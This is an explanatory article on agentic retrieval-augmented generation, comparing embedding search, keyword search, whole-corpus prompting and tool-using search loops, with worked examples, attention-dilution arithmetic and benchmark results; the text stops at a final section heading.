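# Agentic RAG: language models as retrievers, and the costs and failures of long prompts

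## What changes when a language model chooses the passages?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and puts them in a language model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer a question. RAG is used to supply information the model didn't learn in training, such as anything written later and, usually, the contents of a company's private files. Most RAG systems choose the passages with embedding search, which ranks them by the similarity of numerical vectors. The language model plays no part in the ranking.

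In agentic RAG, the language model chooses the passages. It writes the search queries, reads the results, searches again if they fall short, and stops when it judges that it has enough. A model can also read the whole collection without a search engine, either in a single prompt or in batches.

### Tokens, context windows and a corpus of a million tokens

A language model reads text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for programmers, puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Providers bill by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the instructions, question and documents all have to fit inside it. The corpus is the whole collection of documents to be searched for an answer.

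The running example from here on is an imaginary corpus of 10,000 documents, each 100 tokens long, for a total of a million tokens. Each document is a paragraph of roughly 75 words, about the length of a customer complaint or a short news item. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the corpus would fill about 2,500 pages.

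A million tokens is also about the limit of leading models' context windows in late 2026. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The difference equals the longest answer the model may write, 128,000 tokens. At most 9,220 of the 10,000 documents would therefore fit, before counting the question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) all give a limit of one million tokens. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* gives the same figure, taken from Google's own list of models, for the model Google released on 18 November 2026. Some models still in use have much smaller windows. In its chat app, Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.8 a window of 500,000 tokens and most older models 200,000.

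### Embedding search

In embedding search, software splits the documents into passages long before anyone asks a question. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), suggests passages of 300 to 500 tokens that overlap by 10 to 15%, so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its surroundings. (The documents in the running example are short enough to stay whole.) An embedding model, a neural network much smaller than a chat model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

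When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector *q* and each passage's vector *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it ensures that only direction affects the result. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. The system returns the *k* passages with the highest values, where the developer sets *k* in advance.

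With two-dimensional vectors, invented for the purpose, the arithmetic fits on a line:

| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question: "Can I get my money back?" | (4, 3) | |
| A: "Refunds take five working days." | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| B: "Money laundering checks apply to large transfers." | (2, 0) | 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.80 |
| C: "The office closes at noon on Fridays." | (−3, 4) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

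With *k* = 2, the system returns passages A and B. Passage A ranks first even though it shares no words with the question, and the ability to find such passages is the method's main appeal. Passage B is a distractor, a passage that resembles the evidence but does not support the right answer. The system includes it because it always returns two passages, however many useful ones the corpus holds.

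The embedding model computed the vector for A before anyone asked a question, so the search can use only the information about A that the vector already contains. The vector may capture very little of a detail that matters to one question in a thousand.

### Keyword search and rerankers

Keyword search matches words or patterns and needs no embedding model. Its best-known ranking formula, BM25, dates from 1994 and adds up scores for the query words that occur in a document. Rare words count for more. In the running example, a word that occurs in 10 of the 10,000 documents weighs about ten times as much as a word that occurs in half of them. Repeating a word raises the score, but by quickly shrinking amounts. At a common setting, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length score less than twice as much as one. BM25 also lowers the scores of long documents somewhat, since they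 contain more words of every kind.

Grep, a command-line tool, is simpler still. It finds every line that contains a given string or matches a given pattern, but does not rank them by relevance.

On the toy corpus, a keyword search for "money" finds the distractor B and misses A. Searching for "refund" as well would find A, and a language model that writes its own queries can often supply such synonyms. Keyword search has the advantage when a question depends on an exact string, such as a surname, an invoice number or a function name, because different strings of this kind tend to have similar vectors. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Grep All You Need?* that BM25, a keyword method, often beat early embedding models on BEIR, a benchmark of 18 retrieval datasets, when those models had no training for the task. Keyword search is still in use, and in September 2026 Google (2026)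 added a built-in grep tool to its Antigravity agent, which until then had searched files through shell commands.

Many systems run both kinds of search, merge the two lists and pass the result to a reranker. The reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. It can therefore detect that B concerns financial crime and rank it lower, which a comparison of two ready-made vectors may fail to do. A cross-encoder must run once for each passage, which in the running example would mean 10,000 runs per question, so developers apply rerankers only to the best candidates from a faster search. Van Duijn and colleagues advise reranking the top hundred and sending six to twelve passages to the language model.

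### The standard pipeline and its single search

van Duijn and colleagues divide a practical RAG system into seven stages. The system indexes the corpus, turns the user's question into one or more queries, retrieves candidates, reranks them and assembles the best into a prompt. The language model then writes an answer with citations, and the system shows the sources and logs what it did.

A language model may already be used in the second of these stages. It can rephrase the question, split it up, or make up a plausible answer and use that as the query, on the theory that a made-up answer looks more like the real passage than the question does. But it does this before seeing any results. If the search returns the wrong passages, the model that receives them can report the problem or answer badly, but it cannot search again. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Agentic RAG* (2025), the basic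 flaw of most RAG systems is the assumption that one retrieval per question is enough.

Searching once with the user's question is often enough, but it tends to fail when the right query depends on something the searcher has yet to find out. Suppose the running corpus consists of business records, and the question is which bank lent money to the firm that bought Harwell Mills. One document records that Corran Ltd bought Harwell Mills, and another records that Northgate Bank granted a loan to Corran Ltd. A search on the question will probably find the purchase. But the loan record mentions neither Harwell Mills nor a purchase, so the search has little to distinguish it from every other loan in the corpus. The word that would distinguish it, "Corran", is in the first document but not in the question. Better embeddings or a better reranker may help a little, but neither adds "Corran" to the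 query.

Some systems fall between this pipeline and a full search loop. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to output a special marker mid-answer whenever it needs more evidence. The software then runs a search and adds the results to the prompt.

### Three ways to hand over the choice

**Whole-corpus prompting** places all 10,000 documents in the prompt, usually with a number in front of each, and asks the model to name the relevant ones or to answer directly. Nothing filters the documents first, so the model has both the purchase of Harwell Mills and the loan to Corran Ltd and can connect them. It cannot use documents that don't fit in the prompt, which with GPT-6 Astra's input limit means at least 780 documents of the running example. How reliably a model uses a document around page 1,700 of the prompt has to be tested by experiment.

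**An exhaustive scan** gets around the limit by reading the corpus in batches. With 100 documents to a batch, the running example takes 100 prompts of about 10,000 tokens each, and the model judges whether each document is relevant to the question. The method works for a corpus of any size, as long as someone is willing to pay for it. But the model never sees documents from different batches together. If the purchase is in batch 3 and the loan in batch 71, nothing in the later prompt connects the borrower to the question, and the model may well mark the loan irrelevant. It can also miss a contradiction between documents in different batches. A further step that collects the findings can fix some of these errors, but only for documents the model kept in the first pass.

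Agentic RAG usually means **a search loop with tools**. The model starts with the question, a list of tools and no documents. It writes a query or a command. The harness, the software around the model, runs it and puts the results in the prompt. The model reads them and decides whether to search again, open a document in full or answer. Sen and colleagues distinguish this from a fixed pipeline because the model picks its own queries, controls how often it searches and judges when it has found enough. In the Harwell case, the model finds the purchase, reads the buyer's name and searches for "Corran loan". The model can also split a broad question into parts. IEEE Computer Society gives the example of an agent that divides a question about European AI regulation into the law's main provisions, how they apply to cloud providers outside Europe, and how they are enforced.

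The model in a search loop sees only the documents its queries return. Twelve searches that each returned 20 new documents would cover 240 of the 10,000, or 2.4%. The model can't tell from its prompt how many of the other 9,760 are relevant, so it decides when to stop by guessing what they contain.

A loop can still use embedding search as one of its tools. Letting the model choose the passages changes where evidence gets lost. In standard RAG, a passage that the search engine ranks too low never reaches the model, however capable the model is. In a loop, the loss depends on which queries the model tries and how long it keeps searching. With the corpus in the prompt, or in a scan, everything that fits reaches the model, and the risk is that the model overlooks or misreads it. Better language models can therefore improve retrieval under all three of these methods, while under standard RAG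 they mostly improve what happens after retrieval.

### Measuring retrieval

Comparisons of these methods often use two scores. One is recall@*k*, the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first *k* results. If each question has exactly one relevant document, recall@1 is either 1 or 0 for each question, and its average is the share of questions for which that document comes first.

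The second score, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), looks at the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues give, a document with relevance grade *rel* at position *i* contributes

(2^*rel* − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1)

If documents are graded only 0 or 1, a relevant document contributes 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking gets 1.

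Suppose two of the 10,000 documents are relevant, and three searches place them as follows:

| Search | Positions of the two relevant documents | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Y | 3 and 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Z | 1 and 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

Search Z scores higher than Y on nDCG@10 even though it leaves one of the two documents out of the first ten results. Preferring Z is reasonable for a person skimming a results page. But Y is the better search for a language model that will read all ten results and needs both documents, as in the Harwell question, so recall@10 is the better metric in that case.

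Both scores require a ranked list, and a search loop may return only an answer. Evaluators then tend to grade the answer. Sen and colleagues, for example, had another language model, GPT-4o, mark each answer right or wrong against a reference. That measures what the user cares about, but it doesn't separate the ability to find evidence from the ability to use it. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a system can retrieve irrelevant documents and still guess correctly, or retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it.

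## Can a model find the right document when the whole corpus is in its prompt?

When the prompt holds a few hundred documents, the best language models find the right one more often than embedding search does. In the main experiment with 10,000 documents, they do no better than embedding search, and a small model without special fixes almost never finds the right document.

### The prompt format

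*Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a prompt format that later studies have adapted. The prompt opens with instructions and then lists every document, with an identifying number before and after its text. A few worked examples follow, each giving a question about the same corpus, the reasoning, and the numbers of the right documents. The user's question comes last. The model answers with a list of numbers such as [54, 0], which software can use to look up the documents, so the model doesn't have to copy out any text.

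The second number helps because a language model processes text from left to right and can draw only on earlier tokens, not later ones. Its internal representation of the 54 after a document can therefore include what the document is about, which its representation of the 54 before the document can't. The model can then go directly from a question that matches the content to the number. When Lee and colleagues dropped the second number, the average score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro over eleven tests fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

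The average fell to 0.51 when the question came before the corpus, even though this order lets the model use the question while processing the documents. Putting the question last is also cheaper, because the provider can process the corpus once and reuse the result for later questions.

Lee and colleagues compared three leading language models of the time with Gecko, an embedding model trained for retrieval, on 13 text collections. Each prompt could hold about 128,000 tokens, or 328 to 3,306 passages depending on the collection. The average scores, mostly measured as recall@1, were 0.77 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.76 for Gecko, 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Claude 3 Opus. Gemini roughly matched Gecko, a surprisingly good result given that none of the three language models had special training for retrieval.

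The averages combine scores that differed widely by type of question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require the reader to combine passages (as in the Harwell Mills case), Gemini scored 0.42 and Gecko 0.29. On QUEST, which asks for every member of a combined category, Gecko scored 0.54 and Gemini 0.30. When the researchers removed the passages and left only titles and numbers, Gemini's average fell by 0.30, so it was not relying mainly on its memory of these public datasets from training.

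The language models' accuracy dropped at a million tokens. Lee and colleagues also picked the extra passages at random, which made them easier to rule out than those in many real collections. A company's files on a single product, for example, would contain many more passages that closely resemble the right one.

### What a single vector cannot represent

There is a theoretical reason to expect a model that reads the documents to beat one that compares vectors. With vectors of a fixed length, some combinations of documents can never be the top results, whatever the question.

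The problem is easiest to see with vectors of two numbers, which can be drawn as directions on a flat page. Suppose the biographies of Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev point north, east, south and west. Cosine similarity ranks them by how close their directions are to the question's. For a question that points north-east, the top two are Anna and Ben. Anna and Carla can never be the top two, because Ben or Dev is always closer to the question than one of them is. If Anna and Carla are the only people who like apples, no vector for "Who likes apples?" will place both in the top two.

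Wherever the four documents sit on the circle, the two nearest to a query are always neighbours, so two of the six possible pairs can't be retrieved together. With a third number per vector, the four can point to the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every corner is next to every other, and all six pairs become possible. But with 10,000 documents on the flat circle, only 10,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs are possible.

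Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Suppose a corpus has *n* documents, and that for every possible set of *k* documents there must be a question vector that ranks exactly those *k* first. Suppose also that the set must win clearly, so that its lowest-scoring member beats every other document by at least 2γ. Then each vector needs at least *d* numbers, where

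*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents out of *n*. The proof is about packing. Each set needs its own question vector, the required margin keeps any two of these vectors at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit into *d* dimensions.

For 10,000 documents and a margin of 0.2, the bound is 8 numbers per vector if each question has two relevant documents, 33 if it has ten, 233 if it has a hundred and 1,354 if it has a thousand. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search engines mostly cut theirs to fewer than 1,000. So the bound is no obstacle unless questions have hundreds or thousands of relevant documents, in arbitrary combinations.

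To see how real embedding models cope, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It consists of 50,000 invented biographies that list what each person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two people fit each question, and all the answers come from the same 46 people, in nearly every possible pairing. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the relevant biographies into their first 100 results. BM25 came close to a perfect score, since the right biographies contain the very words of the question. (BM25 lost 89% of its score on a 46-biography version once the researchers had swapped the items in the biographies for synonyms.)

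Even with only those 46 biographies to search, the best embedding model ranked less than 60% of the relevant ones in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the 46 biographies and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly.

Vector length can't be the main cause of these scores, so they don't demonstrate the theorem. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per vector are enough for the 46 biographies if an optimiser sets the vectors directly, and the embedding models in their test had at least 1,024. According to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), the best achievable embeddings need a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two other studies that attribute LIMIT's difficulty to training failures and to crowding by irrelevant documents. It adds that on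 realistic benchmarks, too, embedding models often do far worse than their document vectors would allow.

The geometric argument is also limited to systems that use one vector per document. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct questions and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially long, while several vectors per document are enough at a manageable size. A developer who reaches this limit can therefore change the embedding method instead of putting the corpus in a prompt.

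### Ten language models against 26 embedding models

LIMIT is artificial by design. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, August 2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on more ordinary material. It used 37 tasks, most of which involve classifying, grouping or comparing texts. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6 over all the tasks, and the best embedding model, Octen-8B, averaged 77.2.

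Six of the tasks are retrieval tasks, and for these the language models had the whole corpus in the prompt. The scores are recall@1, in per cent:

| Task | Documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best of the 26 embedding models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French reading comprehension | 269 | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| Consumer contracts | 154 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| Public health questions | 172 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Financial questions | 415 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
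| Danish social media | 262 | 33.4 | 31.5 |
| Legal statutes | 82 | 14.5 | 23.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 64.5 on the six tasks, ahead of Octen-8B at 56.0. Three other language models also beat Octen-8B, including Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 62.4 and is an open model small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. Six tasks is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's lead over Octen-8B runs from 0.2 to 16.8 points.

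The loss on legal statutes is odd, because that corpus has the fewest documents. The task is to match the facts of a case to the statutes that apply. El Assadi and colleagues think that Gemini casts its net too wide. For a case about a bank employee dismissed for misconduct, it listed 14 documents from contract law, employment law and other fields, when only four statutes were right. This can't be the whole explanation, since recall@1 looks only at the first document and a long list costs nothing. Gemini must also have put a wrong statute first more often than Octen-8B did. (With four right statutes, even a perfect list gets only 25% on recall@1, which helps explain why all the scores are so low.)

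Too much reasoning may be part of the problem. When El Assadi and colleagues had the smaller Gemini 3 Flash reason less, its score on the statutes rose from 5.7 to 12.0, and it also improved on the other five retrieval tasks. But most embedding models did badly on the statutes too. Only five of the 26 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the four that scored at least 20 were Octen-8B and the three Qwen3 models. Something about those models, perhaps their training data, may matter more here than whether a system uses embeddings or reads the corpus in its prompt.

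Running all 37 tasks cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.11 with Octen-8B. The cheapest language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about $3 and averaged 53.3 on retrieval, slightly below Octen-8B.

The largest of the six corpora has about 89,000 tokens, less than a tenth the size of the running example. El Assadi and colleagues didn't vary corpus size, so their results can't show how the language models' lead changes as a corpus grows.

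### BlockSearch: from 500 documents to 10,000

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues did vary it in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (July 2026). They built BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), from the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. BlockSearch does nothing but read a corpus and a question and write the four-digit code of the best document. Their largest web-search corpus has 10,000 documents and 948,421 tokens, almost exactly the size of the running example.

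An ordinary language model needs a lot of computation to process that much text, because each token attends to, or takes in information from, every token before it. A million tokens form about 500 billion such pairs. BlockSearch reduces this number with block-sparse attention, in which each token in a document attends only to earlier tokens of the same document, and only the question attends to the whole corpus. For 10,000 documents of 100 tokens each, this leaves about 50 million pairs within the documents, plus those between the question and the corpus. However, the model can't interpret one document in light of another, which matters for questions that depend on several documents.

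BlockSearch identifies documents by random codes. Earlier systems numbered documents in order, so a model trained on prompts with 256 documents would never have seen a document numbered 7,421. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained BlockSearch with 256 documents per prompt, but they drew new four-digit codes at every training step, so the model learned to use any code without associating it with a position or a topic. The performance of a version with ordered numbers fell to nearly zero by 5,000 documents.

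For the test they took 400 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions. For each one they put the right document into the corpus along with 24 distractors, which a strong embedding model had picked as the closest matches. The smaller corpora keep all 400 right documents and a random selection of the rest. As a baseline, the researchers trained an embedding model from the same Qwen3-0.6B on the same data. The table gives recall@1 in per cent:

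| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no extra training | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

At 500 documents, or about 45,000 tokens, BlockSearch matches embedding search. At 10,000 it finds the right document for one question in 400.

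Embedding search also loses most of its accuracy, because larger corpora contain more near misses. A typical question has none of its own 24 distractors in the 500-document corpus and all of them in the 10,000-document corpus. Prompt length can't be the cause, since embedding search compares the question with each document separately. The gap between the first two rows is therefore a fair measure of how length affects BlockSearch. It appears at 2,500 documents and reaches 20 points at 10,000. The location of the evidence in the prompt can't explain this gap, because BlockSearch restarts its count of positions at every document, which puts all documents equally far from the question.

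### How attention gets diluted

Attention takes two steps. The model first compares the token it is working on with each token it may attend to, and gives each of those a score *s*. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token *t* is

α_*t* = exp(*s_t*) / Σ_*j* exp(*s_j*)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in view. The result is an average of the information in those tokens, in which each counts according to its weight. BlockSearch does this in 28 layers, one after another, with 16 sets of scores (called heads) in each.

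Every document added to the prompt adds something to the denominator, however irrelevant it is. For a simple example, treat each document as a single token, and suppose that the evidence scores 8 and every other document scores 2. The exponentials are then about 2,981 for the evidence and 7.4 for each of the others:

| Documents | Evidence | All others together | Weight of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
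| 100 | 2,981 | 732 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2,981 | 7,382 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,981 | 73,883 | 4% |

The evidence has by far the highest score in every row, with about 400 times the weight of any other document. But with 10,000 documents, 96% of the total attention weight goes to irrelevant documents, an effect called attention dilution.

Gollapudi and colleagues measured how much of the output of layer 19, where BlockSearch settles on the first digit of its answer, came from the evidence. That share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, because content from other documents replaced the evidence. BlockSearch therefore named wrong documents, which differed from question to question. In 8% of cases at least one head in that layer still scored the right document highest, but BlockSearch produced the correct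 code in only 0.2%.

The larger corpus explains only part of this. In the heads that do the searching, the evidence's attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, and its odds against the rest of the corpus fell by a factor of about 2,800. Making the corpus 20 times as large would by itself reduce those odds by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the evidence's score dropped relative to the other scores. Each document in BlockSearch attends only to itself, so the model represents the evidence almost identically whether there are 499 other documents or 9,999. The question's representation does change, because earlier layers have already mixed it with material from the whole corpus. Dilution in the early layers therefore probably makes the later ones worse at recognising the evidence. Consistent with this, layer 19's outputs for different questions became much more alike,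 with their typical cosine similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.90.

### Two repairs

One fix is to multiply all the scores by a factor proportional to log *N*, where *N* is the number of documents. If the factor is 1 for 100 documents in the example above, it is 2 for 10,000, because log 10,000 is twice log 100. The scores then double to 16 and 4, the gap between them grows from 6 to 12, and the weight of the evidence rises from 4% to 94%.

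Real corpora are less forgiving, since distractors have high scores too and the factor raises those as well. If a distractor scores higher than the evidence, scaling makes matters worse. On MS MARCO with 10,000 documents, the repair lifted recall@1 from 0.2 to about 17, even though the evidence still received only 2% of the attention in layer 19. (Gollapudi and colleagues also tried adding a learned constant to the denominator. It barely helped, as one would expect, since a constant can't offset a sum that grows with the corpus.)

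The second fix restricts attention to selected documents. At layer 16, BlockSearch ranks all the documents by their attention scores, and from then on it ignores all but the top 256. These included the evidence for 96% of the questions, and recall@1 rose to 18.8. The process resembles a search engine followed by a reranker, but it runs in a single pass and without stored embeddings.

With both repairs, BlockSearch scored 20.0 and embedding search 20.2, which is a tie because one question in 400 is worth a quarter of a point. On two other collections, the second repair alone gave BlockSearch its best or nearly its best score, but embedding search stayed ahead, by 79.5 to 78.5 on HotpotQA and by 39.6 to 34.6 on Natural Questions.

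BlockSearch did better than embedding search on LIMIT, but still scored poorly. Gollapudi and colleagues used 10,000 of the biographies, about 1.7 million tokens, and counted an answer as correct if either of the two right people came first. The repaired BlockSearch model scored 13.5% and embedding search scored 2.9%. Neither had trained on questions of this kind. BM25 solves the task almost perfectly with five times as many biographies.

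### From a small model to the leading ones

BlockSearch's collapse to 0.2% is weak evidence about the leading models. BlockSearch is far smaller than they are, and a prompt of 10,000 documents is about 40 times as long as any it was trained on. Leading models can take in a million tokens, and their developers may have trained them to offset dilution in ways that BlockSearch was not.

The arithmetic and the one large model in the experiment are better evidence. In any model that uses softmax, the denominator grows as the prompt gets longer, and BlockSearch is useful because researchers can inspect its internals and measure the effect. Gemini 3 Flash is available only as an online service, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of its decline from 95.0 to 16.2 comes from dilution. But its score stayed within about four points of embedding search at every corpus size, which suggests that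 near misses caused most of the decline.

With all 10,000 documents in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model. That is a disappointing result for whole-corpus prompting, although the test may be harsher than it looks. Some of the 24 documents counted as wrong for a question may answer it. A language model had removed such cases from the training data that Gollapudi and colleagues used, but they describe no similar check on the test questions. Recall@1 is also a strict measure for a system that can pass on several documents. The repaired BlockSearch had the right document among its first five answers for 46% of the questions. Google has since released Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4, which may do better with a prompt this long.

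## How does a model search a corpus step by step?

A model that searches step by step reads a few results at a time and uses them to write the next query. This avoids the problems of very long prompts, provided the model can write a query that leads to the evidence.

### The loop

Most search agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), whose name is short for reasoning and acting. Earlier methods had a model either reason in words or issue commands. ReAct lets it alternate, so before each command the model can write down what it has learned and what is still missing. These notes have no effect outside the prompt, but they stay in it, and the model reads them again before its next command. In pseudocode:

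```
history = instructions + question
repeat up to N times:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is an answer:
        return action
    result = run_tool(action)
    history = history + thought + action + result
return model(history + "Answer now with what you have.")
```

The harness does everything here except the calls to `model`. The model has no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the history each time. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a command, or after N rounds. Developers have set N as low as 6 and as high as 300. The last line, which forces an answer, is optional. *Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that simply ends when the budget runs out.

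### A two-step question

The question "Which bank lent money to the firm that bought Harwell Mills?" takes two steps to answer. Suppose the search tool finds the documents that contain every word of a query and shows one sentence from each.

| Step | Command | Result | The model's next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search "Harwell Mills buyer bank loan" | Nothing | Split the question and look for the buyer first |
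| 2 | Search "Harwell Mills acquired" | No. 2207: "Dunmore Textiles denied that it had acquired Harwell Mills." | Rule out Dunmore and try a plainer verb |
| 3 | Search "Harwell Mills bought" | No. 4118: "Corran Ltd of Leeds bought Harwell Mills." | Look for loans to Corran |
| 4 | Search "Corran loan" | No. 812: "Eastbrook Bank approved a loan to Corran Shipping." No. 7356: "Northgate Bank granted a loan to Corran Ltd." | Check which Corran is the right one |
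| 5 | Open no. 7356 | The full text, with an address in Leeds | Answer "Northgate Bank" and stop |

The model replaced "acquired" with "bought" because "acquired" had led only to a denial. It could write the fourth query only because the third had turned up the name Corran. The last step requires an extra call and helps avoid confusing two firms with similar names. The model then stops because it has a document for each link between the question and the answer.

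### An agent on top of a search engine

Companies that already have a search engine can give the model access to it. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a system of this kind that Microsoft is trying out before release. It allows 15 rounds by default and has four tools:

- `search` takes up to five queries at once and returns up to ten results for each. A result consists of a snippet, the title, the file name and type, and a reference number.
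- `find` looks for given words inside one document and returns up to two passages per search pattern.
- `open` shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting at any line the model chooses.
- `summarize` makes room in the prompt. When the history reaches 128,000 tokens, the harness makes the model write up its findings and list the documents it wants to keep. It then deletes the text of the others.

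The search engine only has to get the right document somewhere into its results, since the model can open several candidates and compare them. Suresh and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Material | AgenticRAG | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BRIGHT | 861 questions, mostly scientific and technical; 5,650 long documents | 49.6% recall@1 | 27.8% for the best embedding model |
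| WixQA | 200 customer-support questions; 6,221 help articles | 0.96 factuality | 0.85 for embedding search |
| FinanceBench | 150 questions about 84 company filings | 92% correct | 94% for the same model when given the right pages |

The BRIGHT result is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other two are for the smaller GPT-5-mini, which scored 43.5% on BRIGHT.

The lead of 21.8 points on BRIGHT reflects both the loop and a final ranking by a large language model. A better comparison for the loop is the same search engine limited to a single search, which scored 8.4%. That is far below the best embedding models, because Microsoft gave up some accuracy to make the engine fast and scalable. The loop, which averaged four or five tool calls per question, raised the engine from that score to the highest in the test.

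No single extra feature explains the improvement. In separate tests, Suresh and colleagues removed summaries, the option to search a document by meaning, and the option to send several queries at once. GPT-5-mini's recall@1 stayed between 43% and 47%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, sending several queries at once reduced the number of tool calls from 6.8 to 4.8.

On FinanceBench the loop came within two points of what the same model achieved with the right pages in hand, so the search lost very little. The filings average 117,000 tokens each, which makes `find` and `open` especially useful. (Suresh and colleagues also report 24.24% for standard RAG. No whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives that percentage, so this baseline probably comes from a different sample or scoring method.)

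The system did worst on BRIGHT's questions about the programming language Pony, where Claude's recall@1 was 7.1%. These questions have about seven relevant documents each, compared with one or two elsewhere. Suresh and colleagues think the loop examines a few documents in depth when it should look at many. Recall@1 exaggerates the problem, though, because even a perfect system would score only around 14% on these questions.

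### Searching with a terminal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, do without a search engine. In their method, direct corpus interaction (DCI), the corpus is a folder of text files, and the model searches it by typing commands into a terminal, as a programmer would. To look for loans to Corran, it might write:

```
grep -r "Corran" corpus | grep -i "loan" | head -n 20
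```

The first part finds every line that contains "Corran", the second keeps the lines that also contain "loan", and the third prints the first 20. The model can also list folders, read part of a file or write a short script. There are no embeddings to compute in advance, and a new file is searchable as soon as someone saves it.

The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions about a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The documents average 5,179 words, which makes the corpus roughly 700 times as large as the running example. Li and colleagues compared DCI with agents that could call an embedding search engine as often as they liked:

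| Model | Search method | Correct answers | Cost of all 830 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal | 80.0% | $1,016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Embedding search | 69.0% | $1,440 |
| o3 | Embedding search | 66.0% | $740 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Terminal | 62.9% | $93 |

The best agent with embedding search, which used GPT-5, got 71.7%. The first two rows use the same model but different harnesses. The terminal version ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own prompts and way of managing a long history. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the harness.

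DCI also did well on two other groups of tests, most of which used samples of 50 questions. On six question-answering datasets, Claude with a terminal averaged 83.0%, against 52.3% for the best search agent in the comparison. But the search agents used models of only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence that the terminal helped. On six ranking tasks, DCI averaged an nDCG@10 of 68.5, against 47.0 for the best reranker or embedding model.

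A model with a terminal can find a document by listing file names, as it did for one BrowseComp-Plus question. The question asks which club a player on the losing side of a 1–0 football match belonged to. Its dozen clues include one yellow card, fewer than 35,000 spectators and a scorer who later credited "technique" over power, but none names a team or a person. The model guessed that the match might be from a World Cup, listed the files from ESPN's British website and noticed one called "England 1-0 Belgium". The match report gave an attendance of 34,520. A newspaper interview contained the scorer's remark about technique and led to the Belgian player Enzo Scifo. The model checked Scifo's date of birth against a teammate's, as the question required, and answered AJ Auxerre. The full run took 80 turns.

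### Fewer documents, more correct answers

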